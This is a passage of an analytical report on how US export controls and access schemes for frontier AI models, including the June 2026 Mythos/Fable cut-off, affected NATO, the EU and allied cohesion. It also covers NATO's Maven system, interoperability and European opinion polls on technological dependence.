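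EU bodies had to wait for access to Mythos. Anthropic and the European Commission met four or five times without much progress. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups called for the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to get access. Anthropic declined an invitation to a parliamentary hearing, citing short notice. OpenAI, meanwhile, offered the Commission access to its new model. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying that the Commission would ensure access to Mythos "if needed" once its powers to enforce the EU's AI Act began in August.

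Commission officials flew to San Francisco to press their case on 29 May. That weekend Anthropic told the Commission it would let ENISA join Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). On 2 June the company announced that it was adding 150 organisations in about 15 countries.

### Whether ENISA and NATO already had the model

The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) lists ENISA and NATO among the European users that the order cut off. The claim seems to come from a Financial Times list of organisations that had been "given access". TechCrunch's *Anthropic scales Claude Mythos to critical infrastructure in 15 countries* repeated that list.

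The claim is wrong for ENISA, which lost an offer of access because of the order but not a tool it was already using. In early June an ENISA official confirmed that the agency had no active access, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. Days later, a source told Agence Europe that the two sides still had to agree on terms, including how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when EU bodies used the model. The Commission did not confirm that ENISA had access until September.

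NATO's position is less clear. CPO Magazine's *Lead EU Cybersecurity Agency to Receive Early Access to Mythos AI* lists it among the organisations that confirmed they would join, which is evidence that NATO was invited but not that it used Mythos. The order also named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June, so any NATO office could have used them for three days at most.

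| Organisation | On 12 June | 12 to 30 June | By September |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Glasswing partners | Using Mythos | Cut off; some regained access from 26 June | Using Mythos 5 |
| Britain's AISI | Had tested Mythos Preview and Fable 5's safeguards | Barred | Not given the newer Mythos 5.1 |
| ENISA | Invited, terms unsettled | Barred | Testing Mythos 5, without Mythos 5.1 |
| NATO | Invited, use unconfirmed | Barred | Unconfirmed |

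### Eighteen days in June

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share an underlying model. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners and sold Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against its use for hacking. The US government said it acted out of a national security concern that users could get around those safeguards. Anthropic replied that the weakness was minor and that weaker models already on the market could do the same things.

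The decision took about a day. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the concern with senior officials on Thursday 11 June, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 the next afternoon. It required a licence before the company could provide either model to any foreign person (Rasser, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, 2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for Americans too. Even parts of the US National Security Agency lost access to Mythos 5, according to DiMolfetta's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026).

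Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. It lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company was still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 to its other partners, including foreign ones. In the same announcement Anthropic promised US agencies, but not allied governments, expanded early access to its most capable new models, staff to work beside government testers, and a share of its compute for government research.

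### What allied governments did

Britain asked for an exemption and had a good claim to one, since AISI had helped Anthropic test Fable 5's safeguards before the release. *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* (Koopman, 2026) cited a Telegraph source who gave Britain "zero chance" of special treatment, and officials who thought any relaxation would more likely apply to everyone. *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026) reported the refusal on 17 June.

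Other governments took the matter to the G7 summit at Evian in France, which opened on 15 June. Over dinner, several delegations discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models, mainly with Lutnick, who had signed the order three days before. The partners could be countries or companies, according to a diplomat cited in *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. On 17 June the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had lunch with the leaders and asked them to set up an American-led coalition with binding rules on safety and on access to advanced models.

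No scheme followed. Reiners observed in October that American controls on frontier models had only tightened since the summit. A list drawn up at the G7 would also have been awkward for NATO, because only six of its 32 members are in the G7. Poland and the Baltic states could have been left off, as they had been left off the diffusion framework's list of favoured countries a year earlier.

The loudest reactions came from France, where politicians from Jordan Bardella on the far right to Jean-Luc Mélenchon on the far left treated the order as proof of dependence. Several called for more support for Mistral. Many of them may run in the 2027 presidential election, which gave them a reason to speak up. The Commission's reaction was milder. Regnier said the order showed why Europe needed more technological sovereignty and that such measures should not discriminate against partners.

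Brussels also opened talks with the White House about access to a private company's product. The EU signed the Pax Silica declaration later that month without obtaining a guarantee of access.

Each of the two theories of alliance behaviour described earlier fits some of these reactions. Britain, which relies on American missiles as well as American models, asked Washington for a favour, as Snyder would predict of a dependent ally. French politicians, who have a domestic developer to back, wanted a way around the American hub, as Farrell and Newman would predict. Within a fortnight, the EU had both asked Washington for a favour and sought a way around the hub.

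Allies could have raised the issue at NATO's summit in Ankara on 7 and 8 July. Stanciuc (2026), in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, expected them to discuss it in the corridors, with little mention in the official programme. According to ICDS's *NATO After Ankara* (2026), the European allies' main unspoken aims were to avoid a public argument with the United States and to look united, and they achieved both. Kacprzyk (2026), in *The Ankara Summit*, reports that the leaders reaffirmed an "ironclad" commitment to mutual defence. This public unity is weak evidence of whether the June order did any harm, because allies trying to avoid a quarrel would have kept quiet either way.

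By October the EU and Canada were preparing a partnership, which Reiners saw as an attempt to strengthen their bargaining position and explore alternatives to American AI. Canada is a sensible partner because it has Cohere, one of the few allied AI developers. Canada is also in NATO, so the partnership would be a hedge against Washington within the alliance.

The Commission had to choose between building European frontier models and spreading existing models through European industry. Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026) reported on 30 November that the EU's special envoy for industrial AI had presented a blueprint asking for simpler rules, faster certification and more investment. Simpler rules and faster certification mostly help firms use AI, whoever made it. This advice could make Europe richer but also more exposed to a cut-off, because factories that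 adopt American models sooner will also depend on them sooner.

### Coercion, export law or haste

Many Europeans read the order as a "kill switch" aimed at them. The French member of parliament Philippe Latombe said it refuted everyone who had claimed that Washington would never disrupt digital services to Europe. Nolan (2026) wrote in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that Washington had effectively used such a switch for the first time. The order singled out foreigners. A former American official told The New York Times it was "absurd" to let advanced chips go to China while barring Canadians from a model inside the United States.

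But coercion normally comes with a demand, and nobody has reported that Washington asked allies to buy more weapons, change a law or drop a tariff in exchange for access. Washington also took the models away from its own intelligence staff.

The law professor Théodore Christakis offers a different explanation. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, argues that the government wanted the models offline for everyone and used the only legal tool it had to hand. Officials reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models for all users. Export controls can stop a company from giving foreigners a technology, even inside the United States, but they offer no obvious way to stop an American using an American model at home. The alternatives were worse:

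- **Emergency economic powers** require the president to declare a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, and they exempt informational materials.
- **The Defense Production Act** lets the government direct production, which is a poor fit for a recall.
- **A product recall** is impossible because no American agency can recall AI software as the Food and Drug Administration can a medicine.

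The US government drew the same line in the 1990s, when it restricted exports of strong encryption but left Americans free to use it.

This explains the shutdown better than it explains what came next. A licensing system lets the government choose which foreigners get access, and the 2025 framework had exempted companies in 18 countries. Anthropic could not verify the nationality of all its users over a weekend, but it could have identified the staff of one British institute. Refusing Britain was therefore a choice, as was the order in which access returned. Washington approved American organisations first, and Mythos 5 remained limited to them after the export controls ended, when the law no longer required Anthropic to distinguish users by nationality.

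Rasser describes the order as a hasty security measure by a government with no standard process for judging such risks. The evidence for haste is good, as press reports describe a ninety-minute ultimatum and some officials reportedly came to see the document that had alarmed them as misleading. The order's legal basis is also unsettled, because a foreigner who types a question to a model on an American server does not receive the software. On 23 June an Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, sued to challenge the order.

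Rasser also mentions the suspicion of retaliation. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought limits on how its models were used. Retaliation would help explain why Washington acted against Anthropic but left OpenAI's comparable GPT-5.5 alone. President Trump reportedly softened towards the company after he met its chief executive, Dario Amodei, at the G7 summit. This is hardly reassuring for the allies, who could lose a service over a quarrel they had no part in.

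Haste and the limits of export law explain the order of 12 June better than coercion does. The return of access in late June and July looks more like a deliberate preference for Americans, though a cautious official might also have started with the organisations that were easiest to vet.

### How much the allies lost

The cut-off caused little disruption. A week into it, Shamir (2026) predicted in *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* that access would return, partly because the order also barred foreign employees whom American labs need. He pointed out that most European firms do not need the strongest model, GPT-5.5 remained on sale, and open-weight models were only months behind. European governments had not yet built American models deeply into their administration or critical infrastructure.

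He made an exception for cyber defence, but even there 18 days probably mattered little. In October, Anthropic (2026) wrote that Glasswing partners had found many flaws but that the reduction in cyber risk was not yet sufficient. If months of access had not been enough for the partners, 18 days without it are unlikely to have changed much for anyone else.

Longer delays do more harm, and the order accounts for only part of them. It was in force for 18 of the roughly 100 days between Anthropic's offer to ENISA and the Commission's confirmation that the agency was testing the model. Negotiations over terms and Washington's say over which foreign partners could return took up some of the rest, but the public record does not show how much each contributed. ENISA got OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is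 now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The AI Act's new enforcement powers may have helped, but OpenAI had been more forthcoming since the spring.

Shamir's argument depends on substitutes being available. The June order covered only one company, so allies could still use GPT-5.5, which reduced the disruption. An order covering every American lab would leave them with only open-weight models and a few developers of their own. By then, their ministries may also rely on AI far more than they did in June.

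### Control of releases since July

In July the White House gained a say over who gets access to both companies' most restricted models. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, relays a CNBC report that the partner lists for Glasswing and Daybreak, OpenAI's similar programme, now need government approval under a scheme called Gold Eagle. The White House calls participation voluntary, but CNBC's two sources disagreed.

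Approval in advance is less dramatic than a cut-off but harder for an ally to contest. Britain could protest against a public order, but a ministry left off an approval list may never learn that it was excluded.

Companies can also leave allies out on their own initiative. In September Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to Britain's AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) also describes this as the company's decision. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that ENISA did not get the new version either, so the EU agency was already a version behind when it began testing Mythos 5.

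The Commission has responded with a European blueprint for structured access to advanced models. It includes a secure testing platform, due by the end of 2026. With that platform in place, negotiators would at least not have to argue next time about whether European systems are safe enough.

### The five signs of cohesion

| | The June order | Restricted models since July |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the capability? | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI |
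| Who pays? | The company and its customers, including foreign ones | The companies and their partners |
| Who can stop its use? | The US government, by letter; the company | The US government, by refusing approval; the companies |
| What happened to cohesion? | Consultation failed and hedging grew, while defence ties held | Access for some allies, on American terms |

Allies' contributions did not fall. Dublin City University's *Don't Look Back in Ankara* reports that NATO members spent an extra $139 billion on defence in 2025 and expected to add a further $250 billion in 2026. Governments set most of those budgets before June, so the figures are weak evidence of the order's effect. Spending on AI is a better test, because the joint-product model predicts that allies will pay for their own capacity once a supplier has refused them. The EU opened its gigafactory tender a month after the cut-off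 with only about €2 billion in firm public funding. Six months is a short time for public budgets, but so far the order has led to many speeches and little new money.

Consultation was weakest on the day of the cut-off, when Washington gave its allies no notice. A White House official later gave an assurance of "an open line of communication", but Britain still received no exemption. Consultation has improved somewhat since, at least with Britain. In early December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. Washington briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, as The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

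In that case, the United States shared a finding but not the model that produced it. Washington gave up little by sharing it and helped protect the American secrets that its allies hold. Britain learned of the danger but could not use the models to look for others. It is not known whether Washington briefed other allies as early.

The allies continued to make joint decisions on defence and trade, but they have made none on access to frontier models. The EU joined Pax Silica, and NATO's summit produced a common declaration. The alliance's American-made Maven system, which helps commanders analyse data, reached full technical capability on 22 June, in the middle of the cut-off, according to NATO (2026).

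Hedging increased, although much of it began before the order. The French intelligence agency that announced in June it was dropping Palantir must have started looking for a replacement well before Lutnick's letter. The partnership with Canada and the calls to back Mistral had more to do with the cut-off.

**Public trust** in American leadership was already falling. Chatham House's commentary *NATO summit is Europe's moment to turn crisis into opportunity* (2026), published on the first day of the Ankara summit, treated the decline as an established fact, and the quarrels over Greenland and Iran are enough to explain much of it. Polls taken after the order can only partly separate its effect from that of the quarrels. Trust among specialists seems to have held. The German Marshall Fund notes that within a week of the order, more than 100 senior American and allied cybersecurity experts signed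 an open letter asking Washington to lift it, so on this question they disagreed with the US government rather than with one another.

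## AI systems that NATO forces share

NATO's operational headquarters have used an American AI system, Maven Smart System NATO, since 2025. Palantir, which France's domestic intelligence agency is dropping, makes the system. It shows satellite images, drone video, intelligence reports and lists of friendly units on one map, and can suggest targets and weapons. NATO uses it to track Russian troops and plan operations, according to a Times report cited in 24 Канал's *НАТО розгорнуло систему штучного інтелекту Palantir для відстеження військ Росії*.

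### What NATO buys in common

NATO members equip their own forces, so the alliance buys mainly what its headquarters need. It bought Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled warfighting system, without a competition. Nine member countries were already using the system in operations, as Rozouvan reported in *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven*. NATO's communications agency, NCIA, wrote in its notice *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) that the purchase took six months.

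Resilience Media's *NATO Deploys Palantir’s AI Warfighting Platform Amid Renewed Push for Interoperability* reported that the parties did not disclose the platform's price. Some press reports gave a figure of €480 million, which is doubtful because it may have been confused with the US Army's $480 million Maven contract of 2024. If NATO paid from its common funds, as it usually does for headquarters software, the United States covered only about 15% of the cost of an American product.

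It is unclear where NATO's version of Maven runs. ThreatCluster's *NATO Integrates AI-Powered Solutions to Enhance Military Intelligence* (2026), an automated news summary, reports that Maven runs on Amazon's cloud, but this may describe the American version. The data come from all 32 members. *Artificial Intelligence and Military Operations Research* (Gustave, 2026), a presentation by the officer leading the Maven project at SHAPE, NATO's military headquarters, shows that access depends on who the user is and how secret the data are. Agreements from the early 1950s protect NATO's archives from seizure by any member, but their drafters had paper files in mind. Palantir must still follow American law, including export controls on updates and support.

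Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* reports that all 32 members have access to Maven, although Fox and Lion's *Palantir Says NATO Maven AI Has No Kill Switch After Starlink* (2026) reports that France and Germany opted out. Both can be true, because a French officer posted to SHAPE can use Maven there while the French army uses something else.

NATO buys cloud systems from both European and American companies. Machi (2021) reported in *Cloudy vision* that the alliance was in a hurry to develop cloud technology that could set common standards for its members. NATO gave the French company Thales a contract for a cloud that troops can take into the field. In November 2025 it chose Google to supply a cloud for a joint NATO-Ukrainian training centre in Poland. The Google system runs on machines disconnected from the internet, so the company cannot shut it down remotely, but NATO will still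 need Google for repairs and updates.

The NATO Innovation Fund has €1 billion from 24 members to invest in defence start-ups over 15 years, or about €67 million a year. The United States, Canada and France do not contribute. France and the United States had less to gain because they have their own public funds for defence start-ups. One of the fund's first investments was in Fractile, a British designer of chips for running AI models. NATO's accelerator, DIANA, includes every member and gives start-ups access to test sites and grants starting at €100,000. Neither programme is big enough to pay for a frontier model.

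| | NATO's Maven | Google's cloud in Poland | Innovation Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the capability? | Palantir owns the software, NATO the data | Google owns the software, NATO the data | The start-ups, partly owned by the fund |
| Who pays? | NATO, at an undisclosed price | NATO | 24 members, without the United States |
| Who can stop its use? | Palantir or Washington, by ending support | Google or Washington, by ending support | Each start-up's home government, for exports |
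| What happened to cohesion? | Wide use in headquarters, but two large armies stay out | Little visible effect | A useful common project, too small to reduce dependence |

### Whether anyone can switch Maven off

In October 2026 Palantir's Louis Mosley told Reuters that neither the company nor the US government could switch off NATO's Maven, Fox and Lion reports. Earlier that month Ukraine had accused Washington of slowing Starshield, the military version of SpaceX's satellite internet service. SpaceX's owner, Elon Musk, said the US military set the limits, and President Trump said he had not ordered them. According to Seyfferth's *Palantir versichert Europa* (2026), Germany's armed forces are doing without Maven despite Palantir's assurance.

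Mosley has a commercial interest, but he may be right that Maven could not be shut off suddenly if it ran on NATO's own computers. Software there does not need a signal from its maker to keep working. If Maven ran on an American company's cloud, Washington could order the company to end the service. Even on NATO's machines, Maven would slowly deteriorate without updates, much as Britain's Trident missiles would without American servicing.

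NATO has protected itself better against the loss of a language model. Gustave lists two models in use in NATO's Maven, Mistral Small and Meta's Llama. Both are open-weight, so an order like the June 2026 one could not have removed them, but they are weaker than the best private models. The Pentagon instead built Anthropic's Claude into its own Maven. When it fell out with the company, officials estimated that removing Claude would take three to twelve months, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site.

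Replacing Maven itself would probably take longer, because staff build their data links and working habits around it. Croxton (2026) reported in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* that the US military has used Maven to replace "six, eight, ten" older systems. Allies that do the same will have no old system to go back to.

### How uneven AI hampers a joint force

*Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (Lin-Greenberg, 2020) explains why allies with unequal AI may struggle to fight together. The article draws on earlier wars and alliance theory and predates current language models, but its main points still apply. For example, a Dutch drone might film a missile launcher hidden in a wood, American software might identify it, and the nearest gun that can hit it might be German.

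The Dutch video first has to reach the American software in a form it can read. Gustave describes NATO staff cleaning data in which some members count fuel in litres and others in gallons, and in which the same tank appears twice. Governments also hold data back. They usually share finished intelligence reports, which hide their sources, but AI systems need large quantities of raw files. Lin-Greenberg points out that these files can reveal how good a country's sensors are. A partner may also misuse what it receives. Turkey, for example, received intelligence for fighting Islamic State and may have used it against Kurdish forces. To corrupt the shared data, an enemy needs to break into only the worst-defended member's network.

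The German commander then has to decide whether the strike is lawful under German rules, which can differ from American ones. Germany and most other allies have ratified the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that governs targeting, but the United States has not. Any ally could lawfully attack the launcher. American military lawyers may also accept a refinery as a target if its exports pay for the enemy's war, but most European ones would not. Software set up with American target categories could therefore propose targets that a German gunner must refuse.

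AI can both cause this problem and help with it. Coalition staffs have tracked each country's restrictions in "enormous spreadsheets", according to CSET's *Coalition Operations*, a September 2026 study from Georgetown University. A program could check a proposed target against all the restrictions at once.

The 1977 protocol also requires commanders to do everything feasible to verify a target. The German commander may see only a marked image and a score, because the software cannot explain its result or because the evidence behind it is secret. Some allies will accept such limited information more readily than others. In a 2018 survey that Lin-Greenberg cites, 40% of Poles trusted AI but only 21% of Canadians did.

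The last difficulty is that AI can speed up targeting without speeding up national approval. Suppose the launcher will move after 30 minutes. Finding it and choosing a gun takes 20 minutes by hand or 2 minutes with AI, and German approval takes 25 minutes either way. By hand the total is 45 minutes, and the launcher escapes. With AI the total is 27 minutes, which is soon enough, but approval's share of the time rises from 56% to 93%. If a second ally then needs another 25 minutes to approve, the total with AI is 52 minutes and the launcher escapes again.

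An American commander would then have good reason to use an American gun, even one in a worse position. If this happened often, allies would have little part in the fighting, and Americans would complain that they carry the burden alone. Something similar happened over Kosovo in 1999, when many allies had few precision-guided bombs and a handful of air forces flew most of the strikes.

Exercises support the claim that AI speeds up military work. A 20-person American team using Maven matched targeting work that took about 2,000 people in 2003, according to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026). In the DASH 3 experiment, American, Canadian and British officers worked with AI on battle management, according to ExecutiveGov. The US Air Force reported that the software produced options up to 90% faster than people did, and that 97% of the best program's options were workable,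 compared with 48% of those people produced.

These results come from the services buying the software, and they measure how fast a staff works, not whether several governments can agree. NATO has less evidence on agreement between governments. It showed Maven at its 2025 interoperability exercise but, for technical reasons, did not formally test it alongside members' other systems. In late November 2026 it held its first AI wargame of this kind, at Oxford Brookes University in England, and has not yet published the results.

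CSET concludes that the main obstacles are political and bureaucratic. NATO's Maven received security approval in a year, while approval on American networks can take 18 months, which is one sign that governments can remove these obstacles.

### Secrecy inside AUKUS

One might expect smaller groups of close allies to share more. AUKUS, a 2021 pact between Australia, Britain and the United States, covers nuclear-powered submarines and, in its second part, technologies such as AI and quantum computing. Commentators sometimes say that the United States has excluded Australia and Britain from its military AI computing.

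The claim comes from Sofi (2026), *Washington Built the AI Infrastructure AUKUS Needs*, an opinion article on a slightly different subject, the Genesis Mission, which links the US Department of Energy's supercomputers. Sofi states that Genesis is not a defence programme. President Trump's order of November 2025 gives American companies a detailed route to those machines but offers foreign partners only to explore cooperation "to the extent appropriate". The first 24 organisations to sign agreements were all American.

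Sofi shows that Australia and Britain have no agreed access to the machines, but not that Washington refused them. The article mentions no rejected request. It also does not cover the Pentagon's own computers, on which the allies may have other arrangements. Sofi argues that the lack of access matters because only machines of this size can train models for tasks such as interpreting sonar. Britain plans a comparable machine of its own by 2027, and Australia is building a top-secret cloud with Amazon.

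The evidence of everyday secrecy is better. The United States and Australia do not recognise each other's security clearances, so a researcher on a joint project needs vetting twice. Australians also have doubts about sharing, because data used to train a model on American machines may not stay under Australian control.

### After the war on Iran

The United States used its own version of Maven in the war on Iran that began in February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and that one strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Officials cited in the press blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) treats this kind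 of targeting as a threat to the moral legitimacy the Western alliance has relied on for eighty years.

A shared system could in principle cause entrapment, since an ally's data might help to fight a war that the ally had refused to join. There is no public evidence that this happened over Iran. European governments that want other suppliers have mostly said that they do not want to depend on an American company for critical military work, which is closer to a fear of abandonment than of entrapment. The access controls on NATO's Maven should limit any leak of data into an American campaign, but an ally would have to trust the people who manage them.

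### European alternatives and the case for buying together

Admiral Pierre Vandier, the French officer who leads NATO's work on modernisation, told Politico that no European system yet matches Maven, according to The European Conservative's *Europe Has No Rival to Palantir’s War AI, NATO Says*. His view is somewhat more credible because France is building the main competitor.

France is preparing to use Arcadia, a competitor to Palantir's battlefield system. The firms behind it include Mistral, Thales, Safran and Airbus, according to The Middle East Observer's *Europe Tests AI Alternative to Palantir's Battlefield System* (2026). France planned to test Arcadia in a NATO exercise in June 2026, Ruitenberg (2026) reported in *France to test its own AI-powered battlefield command in June NATO exercise*, and expects a version ready for field use by mid-2027. The French Army has also developed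 Berthier, a language model for staff officers.

Germany wants its own system next year and has left Palantir off its shortlist, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives*. A person familiar with the choice said the candidates could meet about 80% of the need within a year. The Netherlands uses some Palantir software and wants to replace it within two years. Germany could join Arcadia, but Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Europe's Palantir rival has a Berlin problem* that German officials fear replacing dependence on the US with dependence on France. Similar mistrust weakened the Franco-German fighter jet project.

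The main argument for buying together is that a common system needs fewer connections. If all 32 members had their own systems, linking every pair would take 496 connections (32 × 31 / 2). With one common system, each member needs only one. Bego (2026), in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, warns that national AI systems built for self-reliance may prove incompatible. A common purchase also gives small members a tool they could not build and keeps officers from every country looking at the same map.

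NATO could use a few connected systems rather than one or 32. Four systems need only six connections if every pair is connected, or three if the others connect only to Maven. NATO could keep Maven in its headquarters, require every national system to exchange data with it in an agreed format, and still have Arcadia to turn to if American support ended. That would cost more than a single system, and the connections would need regular testing.

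An early test may come in Lithuania, where Germany is stationing a brigade near the border with Belarus. The German company Helsing says it could supply the brigade with a first version of its new intelligence software, Clarity, within months, according to InternetUA's *Європа шукає альтернативи американському військовому софту Palantir* (2026). In a war, the brigade would probably take orders from NATO headquarters that use Maven.

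## Opinion polls and survey experiments on dependence

European trust in the United States was falling well before the June 2026 order. The European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank, has repeatedly asked people whether they see the United States as an ally, a necessary partner, a rival or an adversary. The share choosing "ally" fell from 22% in November 2024 to 16% in November 2025 and 11% in May 2026, according to Kobzová and Zerka's *Home Alone* (2026). The May poll covered 19,481 adults in 15 countries and ended on 19 May, more than three weeks before the order.

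### Trust in the United States as an ally

The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, runs a second series of polls across all 27 EU countries. In March 2026, 58% of respondents did not see the United States as a trustworthy partner, up from 54% the previous September, according to BSt Europe's *European Trust in the U.S. Falls as Skepticism Toward China Persists*. BSt Europe's *Unequal Trust, Shared Interests*, which the foundation published in October 2026, put the figure at 64%.

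| Measure | 2024 | Autumn 2025 | Spring 2026 | Published October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States is an ally (ECFR) | 22% | 16% | 11% | – |
| United States is untrustworthy (Bertelsmann) | – | 54% | 58% | 64% |
| United States is the EU's most valuable ally (Bertelsmann) | 51% | – | – | 29% |

The Greenland dispute and the start of the war with Iran both came between the autumn and spring polls, so the polls can't separate their effects. The later rise of six points is no easier to attribute to the June order, because even if every interview behind the October figure took place after 12 June, the quarrel over Iran was still going on at the Ankara summit in July. Answers to another question barely changed. In the spring, nearly three in four Europeans said that the EU should "go its own way" (Kommer, Bohrn and Schmidt, 2026, *Europe's Call for Greater Independence*), and 73% said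 so in the October study.

The wording of the questions explains much of the gap between ECFR's 11% and the 36% of Bertelsmann's respondents who still called the United States trustworthy in October. ECFR offered "necessary partner" as an answer, and half of its respondents chose it, while Bertelsmann's respondents had to choose between trustworthy and untrustworthy. The 11% figure does not mean that the other 89% have turned against the alliance. Only 29% of ECFR's respondents liked the idea of replacing NATO with a purely European organisation, about as many as opposed it.

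Many Europeans want both more independence and a close partnership with the United States. In the October study, 62% supported deepening ties with the United States whichever administration is in office, and 73% wanted the EU to go its own way. At least 35% must therefore have agreed with both, in effect favouring hedging.

Trust in the United States is highest in the countries that most need American protection. In the October study, 60% of Romanians, 58% of Poles and 57% of Lithuanians considered the United States trustworthy, compared with 30% of the French and 25% of Germans. This fits Snyder's argument that dependent allies cling to their protector. It also suggests that access to chips hardly affects public trust, because the American rule of January 2025 capped chip exports to Poland, Romania and Lithuania but exempted France and Germany.

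Many Europeans also blame the president more than the country. Most of ECFR's respondents expected relations to improve after Trump leaves office, about the same result as a year earlier. Britons and the French became more hopeful of a return to normal after the US midterm elections of November 2026, according to YouGov's *Following the midterms, Britons and French more hopeful*. If relations do improve, support for European alternatives could fade before the data centres are finished.

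Americans see the relationship more warmly. In the October study, 72% of them considered Europe trustworthy and 73% wanted a deeper partnership. Their top priorities for cooperation were security and defence (51%) and trade (48%). This is only weak evidence that they would support sharing advanced AI with allies, since a voter may like joint exercises and still object to giving allies a model that can break into computers. A narrow majority of Americans (52%) thought Europe should go its own way, so an American president who let allies build their own AI would probably meet little public resistance.

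### Worry about American technology

Concern about a technological cut-off was widespread before one happened. In a survey by SWG and Polling Europe, presented to members of the European Parliament in March 2026, 86% thought it likely that the United States could restrict Europe's access to digital services, and 59% called this a "real and concrete risk". longform.social's *Most Europeans fear Trump could cut off digital services* (2026) takes these figures from Politico. The gap between them shows how much the strength of the wording matters.

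Distrust of the companies is separate from concern about dependence. In a Cluster17 poll in six large EU countries, 84% did not trust American technology firms with their personal data and 93% did not trust Chinese firms, according to TechCentral.ie's *Europeans distrust American and Chinese tech companies over their handling of data* (2026). The sample was 6,698 people (Gülen, *EU survey finds deep distrust of US and Chinese tech firms*, 2026). Someone who fears that a company will misuse data may be happy to see it leave, while someone who fears a cut-off wants the service to stay. Polls on privacy are therefore a poor measure of the dependence that worries governments.

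In a Special Eurobarometer, the EU's survey of digital attitudes, 82% of respondents thought the EU should reduce its dependence on digital technologies from other countries, and 85% thought it should prioritise investment in services that Europeans develop and control. Woman Digital's *Digital Decade 2026* (2026) dates the interviews to February and March 2026. The results came out in June, and press reports presented them alongside the Anthropic order, but respondents could not have known of it.

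### Willingness to pay

Support is lower when a question mentions higher costs. In the same Eurobarometer, 58% would switch to an EU provider "even if it means slightly higher costs", 24 points below the share who wanted less dependence. The two questions also differ in other ways, so cost probably explains only part of the gap.

The national figures vary widely around the average. Trindade Pereira (2026), in *Europeans want less dependence on foreign technologies, study finds*, reports that 76% of Danes would pay more, as would 73% of Swedes and Croatians, but only 45% of Bulgarians and Czechs and 35% of Estonians. The dispute over Greenland may explain the Danish figure. Low incomes might explain the Bulgarian one, though Croatia is not rich either. Estonia is highly digital and has a long border with Russia, and its citizens may be reluctant to offend the ally they rely on. The Swedish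 researcher Johan Linåker gave a simpler reason, that people in some eastern countries see digital tools as a commodity and have other priorities.

People who would switch mostly have practical reasons. In Europalov's *Digital Decade* (2026), 50% said greater security and reliability would encourage them to switch, 49% chose better protection of personal data, and 33% chose reduced dependence on countries outside the EU. A government that wants voters to pay for European AI might therefore do better to promise a service that will stay available than to talk about sovereignty. But a European model that makes more mistakes than its American rival would also be less reliable.

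YouGov asked more than 1,000 people in each of France, Germany, Italy, Poland and Spain between 6 and 16 March about replacing American data storage, video calls, email and payment services. Scott (2026), in *Almost Two-Thirds of Europeans Back Replacing US Tech, Poll Finds*, reports that just over 60% thought replacing them was a good idea and 13% a bad one. Only 40% thought it was realistic, and 41% did not. Germans were the most pessimistic, with 51% calling it unrealistic. In Poland, 38% had no opinion on whether it was a good idea.

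Bertelsmann Stiftung's later survey, *Most Europeans support homegrown digital alternatives* (2026), published in November, did ask about AI. Across the EU, 67% would prefer European AI tools, social media and cloud services to the ones they use now, provided they worked comparably well. The seven-point difference from YouGov's 60% in March is not evidence of the June order's effect, because the countries, services and wording all differ. The condition that the tools work comparably well also leaves out the main difficulty with European AI, which is that the strongest European models are not comparable with the strongest American ones.

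Support for higher defence spending also weakens when people consider the cost. Most Europeans favoured an increase in ECFR's polling, and Cyprus Mail's *Only 11% of Europeans view US as ally, survey shows* (2026) reports that 47% backed joint EU borrowing to pay for it. But ECFR found that more people opposed than supported putting defence ahead of other public spending, with majorities against it in Germany, Italy and Spain. AI data centres would compete for the same money and lack the obvious link to a Russian threat.

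### What buyers have done

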